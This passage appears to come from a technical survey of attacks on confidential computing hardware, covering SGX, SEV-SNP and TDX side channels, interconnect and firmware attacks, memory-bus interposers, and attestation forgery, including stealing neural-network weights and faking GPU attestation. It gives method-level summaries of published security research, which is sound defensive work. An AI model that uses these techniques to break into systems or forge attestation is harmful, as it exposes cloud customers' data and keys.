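Foreshadow (2018) read the memory of SGX enclaves through the L1 cache, the cache closest to the processor core. On affected Intel processors, an instruction could briefly receive data from this cache even when the page tables marked the page as absent. Because the operating system controls the page tables, a hostile operating system could mark an enclave's pages as absent whenever it chose.

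Foreshadow extracted the attestation key from Intel's quoting enclave. With that key, an attacker could sign quotes for enclaves that didn't exist, and EPID's anonymity would have made it hard to tell which machine the key came from. Intel issued microcode that clears the L1 cache when an enclave stops running, and replaced attestation keys through TCB recovery. But with hyper-threading on, another program can use the same L1 cache while the enclave is still running, which is one reason attestation takes the hyper-threading setting into account.

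The underlying flaw, L1TF, remained useful to attackers for years. VUSec, a research group in Amsterdam, combined it with a second weakness, half-Spectre, and found that some cloud providers' fixes were insufficient. The attack put customer data on Google's cloud at direct risk. It also weakened security on AWS but did not directly endanger customer data there.

Skyfall, published in November 2026 by researchers from ETH Zurich and Google, affects AMD processors. It builds on Transient Scheduler Attacks, a group of flaws AMD disclosed in July 2025. AMD's L1 cache uses a short hash of an address to predict where the data is, before a full check confirms the location. If two addresses have the same hash, the processor may briefly use the wrong data. *SKYFALL* (2026) reports that this also happens between the ordinary addresses used by software and physical addresses that the software is not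 allowed to read.

The attack works only if secret data is in the cache. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) describes how a hypervisor can put it there by making a SEV-SNP VM fail to start. The processor loads part of the VM's saved state into the cache before the start fails, then skips the usual clean-up. The researchers recovered register values this way, including a disk-encryption key. They also recovered decrypted microcode updates and data from System Management Mode, a protected mode used by a computer's firmware.

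The theft of the disk key was partly staged, because the researchers modified the test VM's kernel to pause while the key was in the registers. They say a real attacker could use SEV-Step to stop the VM at the same point, which seems plausible because the hypervisor controls the interrupts. Skyfall can read much less of the VM's ordinary memory.

AMD lists microcode for Skyfall dated 12 August 2026 and planned to give server makers the corresponding platform firmware in November, with fixes for embedded chips to follow. Customers have to get the update from the server's maker, so someone who rents a confidential VM depends on the host to install a patch meant to protect the VM from that host. The microcode version in the attestation report can help the renter check that the patch is installed, provided that AMD gave the fix a new security version number (SVN) and the renter's verifier requires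 it.

### Repeated ciphertexts: CipherLeaks and HyperTheft

Encrypted memory can reveal secrets even if the processor leaks no values and the program's memory accesses never vary. SEV-SNP and TDX encrypt memory deterministically, so a host that can read the ciphertext can tell when a program writes the same value to the same address twice.

*CipherLeaks* (2021) exploited this on AMD's SEV. When a VM pauses, the processor encrypts its registers and saves them at a fixed address. By watching that ciphertext for repeats, the researchers recovered private keys from OpenSSL's constant-time RSA and ECDSA code. Following the usual constant-time rules doesn't hide whether a stored value changes. *CipherH* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced a tool that finds such vulnerable code automatically.

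A neural network's weights are harder to recover than a key because they affect whether a ciphertext repeats only through intermediate results, whereas a key bit can determine it directly. Repeats occur partly because a common step called ReLU turns every negative number into zero, so the program often writes zeros to the same place. In *HyperTheft*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2024) recorded these repeats as a long string of ones and zeros and trained a second network to turn it into a set of weights.

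The result is a replacement model that does roughly the same job as the victim's but has different weights. The researchers trained their weight generator on their own models, using the same general type of input as the victim's, such as natural images. Training took about seven and a half hours on one consumer graphics card.

The attacked models were mainly image classifiers, such as ResNet and VGG, along with a model that predicts stock prices. Such models have up to millions of weights, while large language models have billions. For a ResNet that sorted images into ten classes with 90% to 95% accuracy, a simple replacement model was right 68% to 73% of the time. Combining the votes of 21 replacements generated from the same recordings raised this to 91% to 94%.

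The generated weights can also reduce the number of queries an attacker needs to copy a model. To match the victim model's accuracy without these weights, an attacker needed at least 80% as many queries as the model had training examples. Starting from HyperTheft's weights reduced this to about 15%.

The experiments are good evidence that ciphertexts reveal something about a model's behaviour, but they don't show that a host could steal a frontier language model this way. For the Vision Transformer, the tested design closest to a language model, Yuan and colleagues recovered only the attention layers and treated the other layers as public. For the smaller models, they simulated the recordings because SEV-Step didn't work with the firmware they needed, although the simulated and real recordings matched on programs that both methods supported.

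Ciphertext hiding stops the host's software from collecting these recordings on AMD's newer processors, and TDX has a similar protection. Owners of older AMD servers would have to buy new hardware to get ciphertext hiding. Yuan and colleagues suggest adding a little random noise to a neural network's intermediate results so they rarely repeat, and expect the loss of accuracy to be negligible.

### Who should prevent the leaks

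Processor makers leave much of the defense against side-channel attacks to programmers. These attacks are outside SGX's threat model, according to Neela's (2025) teaching slides for Graz University of Technology. *CacheWarp* (2024) reports that AMD acknowledges well-known cache attacks are possible on every version of SEV. According to Hornetz and colleagues, AMD also excludes monitoring of a VM's page accesses from its threat model, and TDX's threat model leaves defense against this whole class of attack to developers.

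In its April 2026 announcement, *TDXRay*, Intel repeats this position and says that software inside the TEE can prevent the attack by following Intel's side-channel guidance. A reasonable argument for this is that the processor can't distinguish secrets from other data, and hiding every program's access pattern would slow down a lot of code that handles no secrets. The oblivious tokenizer also supports Intel's claim that a software fix is possible.

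Hornetz and colleagues reply that developers lack practical tools to find such leaks, let alone fix them. Confidential VMs appeal mainly because they run existing software unchanged, including a whole operating system and many libraries that were not written to be constant-time. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) shows how easily such a problem goes unnoticed. It recovered neural network weights from SGX enclaves through page-level observations and found input-dependent memory accesses in popular machine-learning frameworks. It calls for checks as strict as those for cryptographic libraries.

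TDXRay also recommends hardware changes. Intel could let a VM's owner disable the command that blocks pages, since many VMs never need to move or swap memory. It could also make the cache treat a VM's data and the host's attempts to read it as separate entries, which would remove the timing difference. In the meantime, the paper suggests monitoring for unusual numbers of page faults and cache misses from inside the VM. But a single pass through the tokenizer can expose a prompt, so an alarm may come too late. Jo and colleagues also kept their attack's overhead low to avoid detection.

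In practice, responsibility for preventing side-channel leaks depends on the mechanism. Programmers can't fix Skyfall, so AMD has to. AMD first told programmers to avoid repeated ciphertexts and later added ciphertext hiding to its processors. Programmers are still largely responsible for hiding access patterns, even though the host observes them through functions that the processor makers provide.

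In November 2025, Hornetz and colleagues reported their findings to Intel and to companies that use confidential computing for private AI, including Apple, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI. A user of such a service can't tell from an attestation report alone whether the service's tokenizer is oblivious. Someone has to inspect the measured code for side channels as well as ordinary bugs.

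## Attacks by a malicious host that break isolation itself

A malicious host can make a confidential VM's protections fail by using software and settings that it legitimately controls. It can then read the VM's memory, change it, or pass off a VM of its own as the customer's. Constant-time code is no defence, because the host doesn't have to infer secrets from the VM's behaviour, as a side-channel attacker does when the protections are intact.

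Most published attacks of this kind are on AMD's SEV-SNP. Most of them work because the AMD secure processor, which is part of the trusted computing base, relies on parts of the machine that the untrusted host configures.

### The path between the secure processor and memory

A modern server processor is several small chips in one package. AMD connects them with the Infinity Fabric, which carries data between the cores, memory controllers, attached devices and secure processor. The fabric must route some addresses to memory and others to devices. The correct routes depend on the motherboard and what is plugged into it, so the BIOS sets up much of the routing at every boot.

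The BIOS and the hypervisor can change how the interconnect fabric behaves. This is harmless on an ordinary server, where the customer trusts both, but they kept this ability under SEV-SNP, which treats them as hostile. XCA, a site by researchers at ETH Zurich, calls attacks that exploit this gap *interconnect corruption attacks*. The secure processor can carry out every step correctly and still leave the machine unprotected if its writes never arrive or go to the wrong place.

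### What the secure processor writes at start-up

The most important writes set up the reverse map table (RMP), SEV-SNP's record of page ownership. The table is in ordinary memory, so some of its entries must protect the pages that hold it.

Before SEV-SNP starts, the hypervisor can freely write to the memory that holds the reverse map table. When the hypervisor gives the command to start SEV-SNP, the secure processor fills the table with safe values, including the entries that protect the table's own memory. If those entries are wrong, the hypervisor can rewrite the rest of the table at any time.

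An attacker can use this to tamper with the *guest context page*, where the secure processor stores a VM's launch measurement and policy, including whether debugging is allowed. The secure processor encrypts this page but adds no authentication tag, so only the RMP stops the hypervisor from overwriting it.

The first of the start-up attacks, *RMPocalypse* (2025), exploited the fact that the RMP can't protect itself until it is complete. AMD had other barriers during set-up, but they left a gap that let the hypervisor write its own data into the table. The attack needed only one 8-byte write. It affected every AMD processor generation with SEV-SNP at the time, from Zen 3 to Zen 5 (the designs behind Milan, Genoa and Turin). AMD assigned it CVE-2025-0033 and released new firmware.

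### Fabricked: writes that never arrive

Fabricked, published in April 2026, leaves the RMP's barriers alone and interferes with the route to the table. A normal start-up goes roughly like this:

1. The secure processor starts first and sets the fabric's routes to memory. The host cannot change these later.
2. It wakes the main processor, which runs the BIOS.
3. The BIOS sets the routes to devices and asks the secure processor to lock them.
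4. The hypervisor asks the secure processor to start SEV-SNP, and the secure processor fills in the RMP.

Schlüter and colleagues modified a BIOS so that it never requested the lock in step 3. The secure processor didn't check for the lock and started SEV-SNP anyway. This alone gained them little, because SEV-SNP does nothing security-critical at device addresses.

The attack exploited a difference in how the fabric routes memory accesses. It follows the memory routes when a main core accesses memory, but checks the device routes first when the secure processor does. The hypervisor could therefore assign the RMP's addresses to a nonexistent device during step 4. The fabric discarded the secure processor's writes, and start-up finished without an error, leaving the table in memory with whatever the hypervisor had put there.

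The researchers then used their control of the RMP in two ways. First, they turned on debugging for a VM whose owner had forbidden it. They didn't have the encryption key for the guest context page, so they couldn't choose its contents. But when they replaced the ciphertext of the 16-byte block that holds the debug setting, the block decrypted to effectively random bits, which turned the setting on half the time. An attacker should therefore need two attempts on average, and over 1,006 runs the researchers needed 1.97. The whole process took 1.59 milliseconds on average. After that, the secure processor would decrypt or alter the VM's memory on request.

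The host would do this after the customer had checked the attestation report. A later report might show a garbled policy, although the host could presumably restore the original ciphertext during the check.

In the second demonstration, the researchers forged an attestation report, and the attack worked every time. They started a harmless VM, copied its encrypted measurement, then started a malicious VM and pasted the copy into its guest context page. The secure processor uses the same key for these pages until the server restarts, so it accepted the pasted value and signed a report describing the harmless image.

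Forgeries made with Fabricked are less powerful than those made with BadFuse, which lets an attacker sign reports for any firmware version. In Fabricked, the secure processor still signs the report, using the key for the firmware it is actually running. A minimum-version check can therefore exclude unpatched servers if the fix raised the security version number (SVN).

Schlüter and colleagues reported the flaw to AMD in August 2025, and AMD acknowledged it and assigned CVE-2025-54510. They tested the attack on one Zen 5 processor, the EPYC 9135. They had no suitable motherboard for older generations, and they did not try the attack on rented cloud machines because a faulty BIOS could have disabled the machines.

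Many motherboards accept only a BIOS signed by their manufacturer, which would hinder an intruder who had broken into the hypervisor but not a cloud provider that designs its own motherboards, as several do. The signature check is also separate from SEV-SNP. Fabricked is therefore mainly a threat from the provider, the party that confidential computing is supposed to exclude.

### BreakFAST and Staleus: attacks without a modified BIOS

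BreakFAST, the same group's next attack, was made public in May 2026 and requires control of only the hypervisor. It redirects the secure processor's writes to a target the attacker chooses, whereas Fabricked discards them.

The attack targets the fabric's control network, a 4 GB range of addresses that contains the settings of every component on the chip. Each request on this network has a privilege level from 0, the highest, to 7. The secure processor has level 0 and the hypervisor has level 7, so the hypervisor can't directly change the settings that protect confidential VMs. *BREAKFAST*, by Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, showed that the hypervisor could get the secure processor to change them instead, which is known as a *confused deputy* attack.

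The hypervisor could move the address range of certain on-chip components so that it overlapped ordinary memory. It then requested a routine operation on that memory, such as moving a page. The secure processor checked the address and issued the write with level 0 privileges, but the fabric delivered it to the overlapping component instead of memory.

The researchers used this to switch off the check that keeps devices out of confidential VMs' memory, which again let them forge attestation and enable debugging. The attack took 1 to 25 milliseconds and always worked, on both a Zen 4 and a Zen 5 processor. AMD acknowledged that the attack falls within SEV-SNP's scope and published a security bulletin listing CVE-2025-61971 and CVE-2025-61972, according to XCA's *BreakFAST* (2026).

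Processor cores keep recently written data in their caches and copy it to memory later. When the secure processor accesses memory, the hardware normally checks the caches first for a newer copy. *STALEUS* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2026), presented in August, showed that the hypervisor could turn this check off. The secure processor and the main cores could then see different data at the same address.

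The hypervisor could leave old data for a page in a cache, then hand the page over to the secure processor. When the cache later wrote that data back to memory, it overwrote what the secure processor had written, even though the RMP no longer allowed the hypervisor to write there. The researchers used this to forge a guest context page and gain full access to a VM that had passed attestation.

They could also make a VM's recent writes disappear, violating the rule that a VM must read back what it last wrote. In one test, they discarded random numbers that the Linux kernel had just supplied to a program. This left the program with the page's previous contents, so any keys it generated from them could be predictable. AMD assigned the flaw CVE-2025-54509.

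### Mior: a graphics card in place of memory

Mior, which became widely known in November 2026, also attacks the RMP's start-up. As in Fabricked, the attacker modifies the BIOS to leave the routing settings unlocked. But in Mior, the secure processor's writes go to a real device, which can store and return them.

According to The Hacker News, the researchers used a graphics card because they believe the secure processor reads the values back to check them. The card returned the right values, so start-up finished normally, but part of the real RMP stayed uninitialised, including the entry that protects the table. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes the attack as software-only, although the server must contain a suitable device, as many cloud servers already do.

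The team tested an EPYC 9135 and succeeded in all 1,000 attempts to enable debugging and access a VM's memory. It also copied a harmless VM's measurement into a malicious one. Ciphertext hiding was on in both tests but didn't stop the attacks, because the secure processor decrypted the data. The team thinks Zen 3 and Zen 4 may be vulnerable too, but it couldn't change the BIOS on those machines.

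AMD lists SEV firmware dated 12 August 2026 as the fix. It planned to give server makers the matching platform firmware in December, a month after news outlets reported the attack, and to release fixes for embedded chips later.

| Attack | What goes wrong | What the attacker must control | Affected in tests or according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMPocalypse | The hypervisor writes to the RMP during set-up | Hypervisor | Zen 3, 4 and 5 |
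| Fabricked | The secure processor's writes disappear | Hypervisor and BIOS | Zen 5 |
| BreakFAST | Its writes change protected settings | Hypervisor | Zen 4 and 5 |
| Staleus | It sees outdated memory, and old data overwrites its work | Hypervisor | Zen 4 and 5 |
| Mior | Its reads and writes go to a device | Hypervisor, BIOS and a device such as a graphics card | Zen 5 |

Researchers normally keep a flaw secret until the people who run the affected machines can install a patch. When the flaw lets a malicious host break isolation, those people are the cloud providers, so, as Schlüter and colleagues observe, the possible attackers have to hear about it before the possible victims do.

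### The stack pointer and the microcode

A malicious host can also attack a VM without using the fabric, by changing how the processor core runs the VM's instructions. StackWarp, published in January 2026, targets the stack, the area of memory where a program keeps local variables and the addresses it returns to after each function. A register called the stack pointer marks the current position in the stack. To save time, AMD's cores track small changes to this pointer in a separate circuit called the stack engine.

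*StackWarp*, by Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, shows that a malicious hypervisor can shift a confidential VM's stack pointer by changing a setting of this circuit. The hypervisor makes the change from one of a core's two hardware threads while the VM runs on the other. The VM's memory stays encrypted and the RMP stays intact, but the VM now accesses its own data at the wrong address, so it may use the wrong variable or return to the wrong function. With careful timing, an attacker can use such errors to get past a password check.

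AMD assigned CVE-2025-29943 and fixed the flaw in microcode. A customer whose VM policy forbids running two threads on one core should also be protected, because the attack depends on sharing the core.

The other route is to replace the microcode, the low-level code that controls how a core carries out many of its instructions. SEV-SNP relies on microcode for some of the RMP's checks. The host can load microcode updates, but the processor should accept only those signed by AMD. In February 2025 Google's security researchers disclosed a flaw, known as EntrySign (CVE-2024-56161), that let them get AMD processors to accept updates they had written themselves.

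AMD signed a short value calculated from each update, as is usual. But it calculated that value with AES-CMAC, a function meant for two parties who share a secret key, when it needed a hash function. Anyone who knows the key can construct a different update with the same value, and AMD's signature is then valid for both. Every processor had to contain the key, and AMD had used an example key printed in a public NIST document. To demonstrate the flaw, the Google team loaded an update that made the processor's random-number instruction always return 4.

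AMD replaced the function with a secure one. The cause was an ordinary cryptographic mistake in a trusted component, not the settings that the host controls.

### A design fault or ordinary hardening?

The ETH Zurich group attributes the fabric attacks to a flaw in the underlying design. Giersfeld and colleagues write of "multiple systemic weaknesses" in AMD's interconnect. XCA argues that the fabric's configuration involves dozens of components with subtle dependencies, too many to test exhaustively or verify formally, and that a secure design would have to start over, beginning with the interconnect. On this view, researchers will keep finding unchecked settings even if AMD adds a check for each published attack.

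The best evidence for this is that similar routing of memory accesses to devices recurs across three attacks. Schlüter and colleagues named two root causes of Fabricked. One was the missing check for the lock, which new firmware can add. The other was that the fabric applies device routes to the secure processor's memory accesses, and they couldn't tell whether AMD could change this without a new generation of chips. Giersfeld and colleagues list essentially the same behaviour as a root cause of BreakFAST. Mior also sends memory accesses to a device, and its team says the flaw is separate from the one AMD fixed after Fabricked.

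AMD's record also supports a more favourable reading. It accepted these reports as valid, assigned identifiers and released firmware or microcode updates, and so far customers haven't had to discard their servers because of the attacks. The researchers reported Fabricked, BreakFAST and Staleus within about two months in 2025, before AMD could have applied the lessons of the first to the other two, so the attacks were less a series of failed repairs than they appear. A group that studies a neglected component often finds several bugs in a row, and the component usually becomes safer afterwards.

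The two readings are compatible. Relying on a path that the attacker can configure was a design fault, since AMD itself classed the BIOS as untrusted in its threat model. The fix needs new hardware if firmware cannot lock every relevant setting before the secure processor uses the fabric. What AMD changes will be a better test than the number of future CVEs. If the secure processor's memory accesses always followed the protected memory routes, and it used its highest privileges only for operations that required them, whole groups of these attacks should stop working. If AMD only adds checks for known settings, more attacks like Mior are likely.

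### Comparable flaws in TDX

Intel's TDX also has to start safely on a machine with an untrusted BIOS. Intel uses signed start-up code and MCHECK to verify the configuration, and both run on the main processor. According to XCA's *Staleus* (2026), the Staleus attack doesn't apply to TDX because TDX has no separate security processor like AMD's at its root of trust. It is not known whether an attack like BreakFAST could work, since Intel's chips also have internal control networks and outsiders have studied them little.

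TDX has had serious flaws. In a 2026 review of the TDX module, Google found that a hostile host could turn a confidential VM into a debuggable one while moving it between servers (CVE-2025-30513). The host could then read the VM's memory, much as in the attacks on AMD's guest context page. In November 2026 Intel also disclosed critical flaws in TDX software (Kovacs, 2026, *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday*).

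AMD's openness explains at least part of the difference in published attacks. Schlüter and colleagues wanted to examine both companies' products, but gave up on Intel because its checking mechanism is proprietary and undocumented. They turned to AMD because it had published source code for some of its secure processor firmware and for its chip initialisation code. Schlüter and Shinde found the setting behind Staleus partly by reading AMD's graphics drivers in the Linux kernel. An earlier Google review of TDX considered a malicious BIOS and found no weakness, but the reviewers complained that they lacked specifications and source code.

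Openness can't be the whole explanation. Researchers repeatedly broke Intel's SGX, which was also closed. AMD's separate secure processor also makes its design depend on the fabric in a way that TDX does not. Still, the lack of a published start-up attack on TDX is only weak evidence that none exists. A customer choosing between the two would learn more from how each company handles reported flaws and whether the attestation report shows that a server has the fix.

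## Physical attacks on the memory bus and the chip

A server's processor and memory modules exchange data over a set of wires called the memory bus. Everything a TEE stores in memory crosses the bus encrypted. Since 2024, researchers have defeated this protection several times without breaking the cipher, mostly with an *interposer*, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot.

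A *passive* interposer records the traffic. Scalable SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP use deterministic encryption, so anyone with the recording can tell when a value returns to the same address. An *active* interposer changes the traffic. None of the three designs guarantees freshness against a physical attacker, so the interposer can replay old ciphertext, which still decrypts correctly and which the processor treats as current.

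Addresses cross the memory bus unencrypted. In *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2020), Lee, Jung and colleagues used these addresses to follow an enclave's memory accesses, although only accesses that miss the processor's caches reach the bus. Published estimates put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000, and companies that relied on TEEs often argued that only a well-equipped laboratory could attack them this way. Chuang and colleagues have since shown that a hobbyist can do it for less than $1,000.

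### Five attacks, 2024 to 2026

DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of server memory. Current servers use DDR5.

| Attack | Disclosed | Equipment | Memory | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | December 2024 | About $10 | DDR4 and DDR5 | Broke SEV-SNP's memory protection and attestation |
| WireTap | September 2025 | Under $1,000 | DDR4 | Extracted SGX attestation keys |
| Battering RAM | September 2025 | About $50 | DDR4 | Read and changed SGX enclave memory, falsified SEV-SNP attestation |
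| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Under $1,000 | DDR5 | Extracted the key behind SGX and TDX attestation, and signing keys from a SEV-SNP VM |
| DDRop | September 2026 | $159 | DDR5 | Exposed a TDX VM's memory, forged a TDX measurement, replayed old data on SEV-SNP |

BadRAM alters a small chip on the memory module, without using an interposer. The chip stores the module's size, which the processor reads at start-up. According to SecurityWeek, the attack makes the module appear larger than it is. Some addresses then lead to the same physical memory as others, so an attacker can reach a protected page through an address that the RMP doesn't protect. On some modules, software alone can make the change, according to Creative Collaboration's *AMD’s trusted execution environment blown wide open by new BadRAM attack* (2024).

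BadRAM is easy to fix because trusted firmware can check at boot whether two addresses map to the same memory location. Intel's firmware already did this for TDX and Scalable SGX, and AMD added a similar check. *Rogue Memory* notes that early SGX's integrity and freshness guarantees would have stopped almost all of the attack.

Battering RAM gets past the boot-time check because its interposer passes traffic through unchanged while the server starts, and begins redirecting addresses later. The attack has different results on Intel's Scalable SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP because they assign keys differently. Scalable SGX encrypts all enclaves' memory under one key, so an attacker can redirect their own enclave to another's ciphertext and have the processor decrypt it. SEV-SNP gives each VM its own key, which limits the attacker to moving or replaying ciphertext. That was still enough to falsify attestation,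 as Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, explains in its comparison of the attacks.

WireTap only reads traffic on the memory bus and does not alter it. It extracted an SGX signing key in under 45 minutes and used it to forge quotes that Intel's verification library accepted. It then used one forged quote to join the test version of the Secret Network, the blockchain that SGX.Fail had broken in 2022, and received the secret from which the network's nodes derive their keys. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, *WireTap* recommends that such networks stop admitting anyone who merely presents a valid quote.

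### TEE.fail: stealing the key behind the quotes

TEE.fail applied the same approach to DDR5. Chuang and colleagues built their interposer with second-hand parts and a second-hand logic analyser, a device that records digital signals. The interposer could monitor only one of at least 16 memory channels. The attacker therefore also has to control the server's operating system, to place the target's data on the monitored channel and make sure it leaves the processor's caches.

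The researchers mainly targeted the Provisioning Certification Key (PCK), which both SGX and TDX attestation rely on. Intel's provisioning certification enclave signs with this key using ECDSA, so anyone who learns the nonce of a single signature can calculate the key.

The signing code processes the nonce a few bits at a time and looks up a precomputed value for each group of bits. If the groups were four bits long, a 256-bit nonce would take 64 lookups, each with 16 possible results. Constant-time code hides which table entry the program uses, but the program still writes the result to memory, where deterministic encryption gives each possible result a recognisable ciphertext. Chuang and colleagues built a dictionary of these ciphertexts, matched the recorded ones against it and recovered the key from a single signing operation.

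The machine was fully patched, and Intel's data rated it "UpToDate". With its PCK, the researchers could certify an attestation key of their own and sign any report they liked, on any computer:

`Intel root → intermediate authority → stolen PCK → attacker's attestation key → forged report`

The signatures on a quote forged this way are all valid. In one demonstration, the researchers forged a TDX quote with nonsensical measurements, and it still verified as "UpToDate". The attack takes about 15 minutes according to the Ritual essay, or three according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). Either is short enough for a maintenance visit, though setting up the equipment and the modified operating system takes longer.

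Intel can't fix this with a microcode update because, according to Chuang and colleagues, such updates can't change the memory encryption engine. Intel could revoke a PCK it knew was stolen, but the thief could extract another from a different server.

The researchers also showed that better protection for Intel's own enclaves would not be enough. Without attacking the attestation system, they recorded the memory traffic of the Secret Network's enclave and extracted a node's private key, which they used to obtain the master key for the whole network. On an AMD Zen 5 server, they extracted signing keys from OpenSSL's constant-time ECDSA code inside a SEV-SNP VM, even with ciphertext hiding enabled.

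### Passing NVIDIA's attestation without a TEE

NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs can protect the data they process and sign their own attestation reports. A customer who rents a confidential VM with one of these GPUs receives a TDX quote for the VM and a report for the GPU.

Chuang and colleagues forged the quote and took a genuine GPU report from a different computer. Nothing tied that report to a particular VM, so they could present it as their own. They tried this on two applications, one for running code notebooks and the other a front end for a language model. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation while the work ran without any TEE protection.

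The researchers did not extract a key from the GPU. If a GPU report identified its VM, an attacker could no longer use a report from an unrelated machine, but could still forge the VM's part of the evidence with a stolen PCK.

### DDRop: writes that disappear

TEE.fail can steal secrets but can't change what is in memory. Its equipment was also bulky and made the memory run slower than normal, which a provider might notice. DDRop's interposer is compact, takes minutes to install and runs at DDR5's native speed. De Meulemeester and colleagues put the parts for each set at $159, assuming a batch of ten and excluding design and assembly.

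DDR5's new command format makes Battering RAM's redirection impractical. DDRop instead corrupts selected write commands so that the memory module discards them, and suppresses the error signal that would alert the processor. The processor continues as if the write had succeeded, and the old contents stay in memory. In the earlier example, if the lost write was the one setting the balance to €20, the program would next read €500.

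An attacker who can drop memory writes can control entries in a VM's secure page tables. When the TDX module adds a page to these tables, it first fills the page with empty entries. De Meulemeester and colleagues dropped those writes, so the page kept data they had prepared earlier, which decrypted to valid entries of their choosing. Their own VM could then map any physical address in the server, and this step worked every time.

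Their options then depended on TDX's integrity mode. The default, logical integrity, has no authentication tags, so the attacker's VM can overwrite another VM's encrypted data. As in Fabricked, the altered data decrypts to random bits, so each attempt has a 50% chance of turning on debugging, and at least one of five attempts would succeed about 97% of the time. The hypervisor can then request the victim's memory in plaintext and put the original ciphertext back, leaving the VM running and its attestation status unchanged.

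Cryptographic integrity blocks this attack because the tag doesn't match when one VM overwrites another's data. But it doesn't stop an attacker from changing the records of their own VM, which the processor encrypts under that VM's key. The researchers started their own VM and replaced its launch measurement with a legitimate VM's. In both modes, the TDX module then produced a valid report containing the false measurement.

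| Result | Logical integrity (default) | Cryptographic integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Read a victim VM's memory through debug mode | Yes, 50% per attempt | No |
| Give the attacker's own VM a false measurement | Yes | Yes |

A customer who checks which mode a server uses can therefore protect a running VM from the debug attack, but can't be sure that the VM is theirs.

On AMD servers, DDRop can make a SEV-SNP VM continue with outdated data, even if the VM's software has no bugs. The debug-mode and false-measurement demonstrations are on TDX. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that DDRop is the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system, whereas earlier attacks could only read data. Intel had some warning, since it credits two researchers at the security company Fortanix with describing a possible attack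 in which an interposer replays old data.

### Extracting an SGX root key from an old chip

Keys inside the processor never cross the memory bus. Mark Ermolov, a researcher at the security company Positive Technologies, spent several years gaining access to them on Gemini Lake, a family of low-cost Intel chips for small PCs.

In August 2024 Ermolov announced that he had extracted the two root keys that SGX uses for attestation and sealing. The chip stored them in encrypted form, so Mithril Security judged them useless to an attacker. In March 2025 Positive Technologies published *Last barrier destroyed, or compromise of Fuse Encryption Key*, about a key that protects secrets in the chip's fuses. On 31 March 2026 Ermolov said he had the Global Wrapping Key. According to Intel (2026), this key decrypts the chip's own SGX key, so Mithril Security's argument no longer holds for these chips.

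Ermolov had physical access to the machine. Intel says the machine lacked current updates and a write protection that manufacturers should switch on, and that he gained access through flaws Intel had already fixed, some dating back to 2017. Only Gemini Lake and its successor, Gemini Lake Refresh, are affected, and TDX is not. Intel planned to update its attestation data for these chips so that verifiers would see the relevant advisory. A service that accepts SGX quotes from old PCs should probably refuse this family entirely, because the owner of such a PC can choose not to update it.

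The direct consequence for servers is small. The flaws that gave Ermolov access exist in only four chip families, according to Intel (2024). One of them, Denverton, is used in servers but doesn't support SGX, and Xeon processors are not affected. The extraction does weaken the assumption that secrets in a chip's fuses will stay protected for the life of the product. Shen and Qin's extraction of the root seed from EPYC Milan is more worrying for cloud customers, because it works on a server and needs only software.

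### Should a TEE withstand its operator?

Intel and AMD don't dispute that the bus attacks work. The attack described by Chuang and colleagues affects fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6, but Intel still considers physical interposers out of scope. AMD said it planned no fix for the same reason in its responses to Battering RAM (*SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, 2025) and TEE.fail (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025).

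Both companies had already stated these limits in their technical papers of 2020 and 2021, so a customer who read them had fair warning.

However, *BadRAM* (De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues, 2025) summarises the sales message as "TEEs lock out the cloud provider". A provider owns the building and employs the people who replace failed memory modules, so a guarantee that excludes physical access leaves out much of what that provider can do. The Confidential Computing Consortium, whose members include Intel and AMD, also lists bus monitoring among the basic attacks that a TEE should resist. The researchers are right that the exclusion is hard to reconcile with the product's purpose, though how much it matters depends on who might gain physical access to the machine.

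The Ritual essay describes Google's data centres as having armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control, and says Amazon and Microsoft run comparable sites. An outsider is very unlikely to get in with an interposer. An employee or contractor with access to the racks has a better chance, but also needs control of the server's host software. A large provider can give rack access and control of host software to different people. Memory modules normally can't be changed while a server is running, so installing an interposer should also leave an unexplained shutdown in the records.

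These controls protect the customer from a dishonest employee but not from a decision by the company itself. They also help less as attack equipment gets smaller. With DDRop, the attacker needs one short visit and then does everything through software.

An attacker could use the supply chain to install an interposer or altered memory module in a server before it reaches the data center, where guards would not then prevent the attack. De Meulemeester and colleagues list this among the ways to install DDRop. The attacker would still need to control the host software and know which machine would run the target's VM. A provider can inspect new servers for unexpected boards, but its customers cannot confirm that it did.

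**Legal compulsion.** A government could order a provider to install an interposer and keep it secret. The Ritual essay cites US national security letters, which can forbid recipients to disclose them. The government issued over 11,000 of these letters in 2023, but that number is a poor measure of this risk because the letters cover limited kinds of records, such as subscriber details. Forcing a company to tamper with a server or hand over a processor's signing keys would need some other legal power. The essay calls the idea of compelling a chip maker to surrender root keys speculative, but Intel does keep such keys for many of its processors.

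The essay also quotes a different view from Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google. She calls it a mistake to try to remove the host from the trust boundary, since no security layer has ever been perfect. She thinks the product is valuable because it makes forced disclosure of customer data too expensive, and argues that a provider has no business reason to steal from customers when one whistleblower could ruin it. This is a reasonable defence of confidential VMs at a large provider, but it depends on the provider having a reputation to lose.

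Many blockchain networks let anyone run a node anonymously by presenting a valid attestation report, so the attacker can be the machine's owner, with unlimited time and privacy. Chuang and colleagues showed that a dishonest operator on BuilderNet, which uses TDX to assemble blocks of Ethereum transactions, could read its configuration secrets and trade ahead of its users without detection. In this setting, excluding physical attacks from the threat model removes nearly all the protection. Adding more operators weakens confidentiality, because any one of them can leak a shared secret, but it helps integrity, because honest operators can notice when results disagree.

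### Proving that a machine is in a guarded building

After WireTap and TEE.fail, the affected networks restricted who could join. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, every network that published a response either already checked more than the attestation report or started to.

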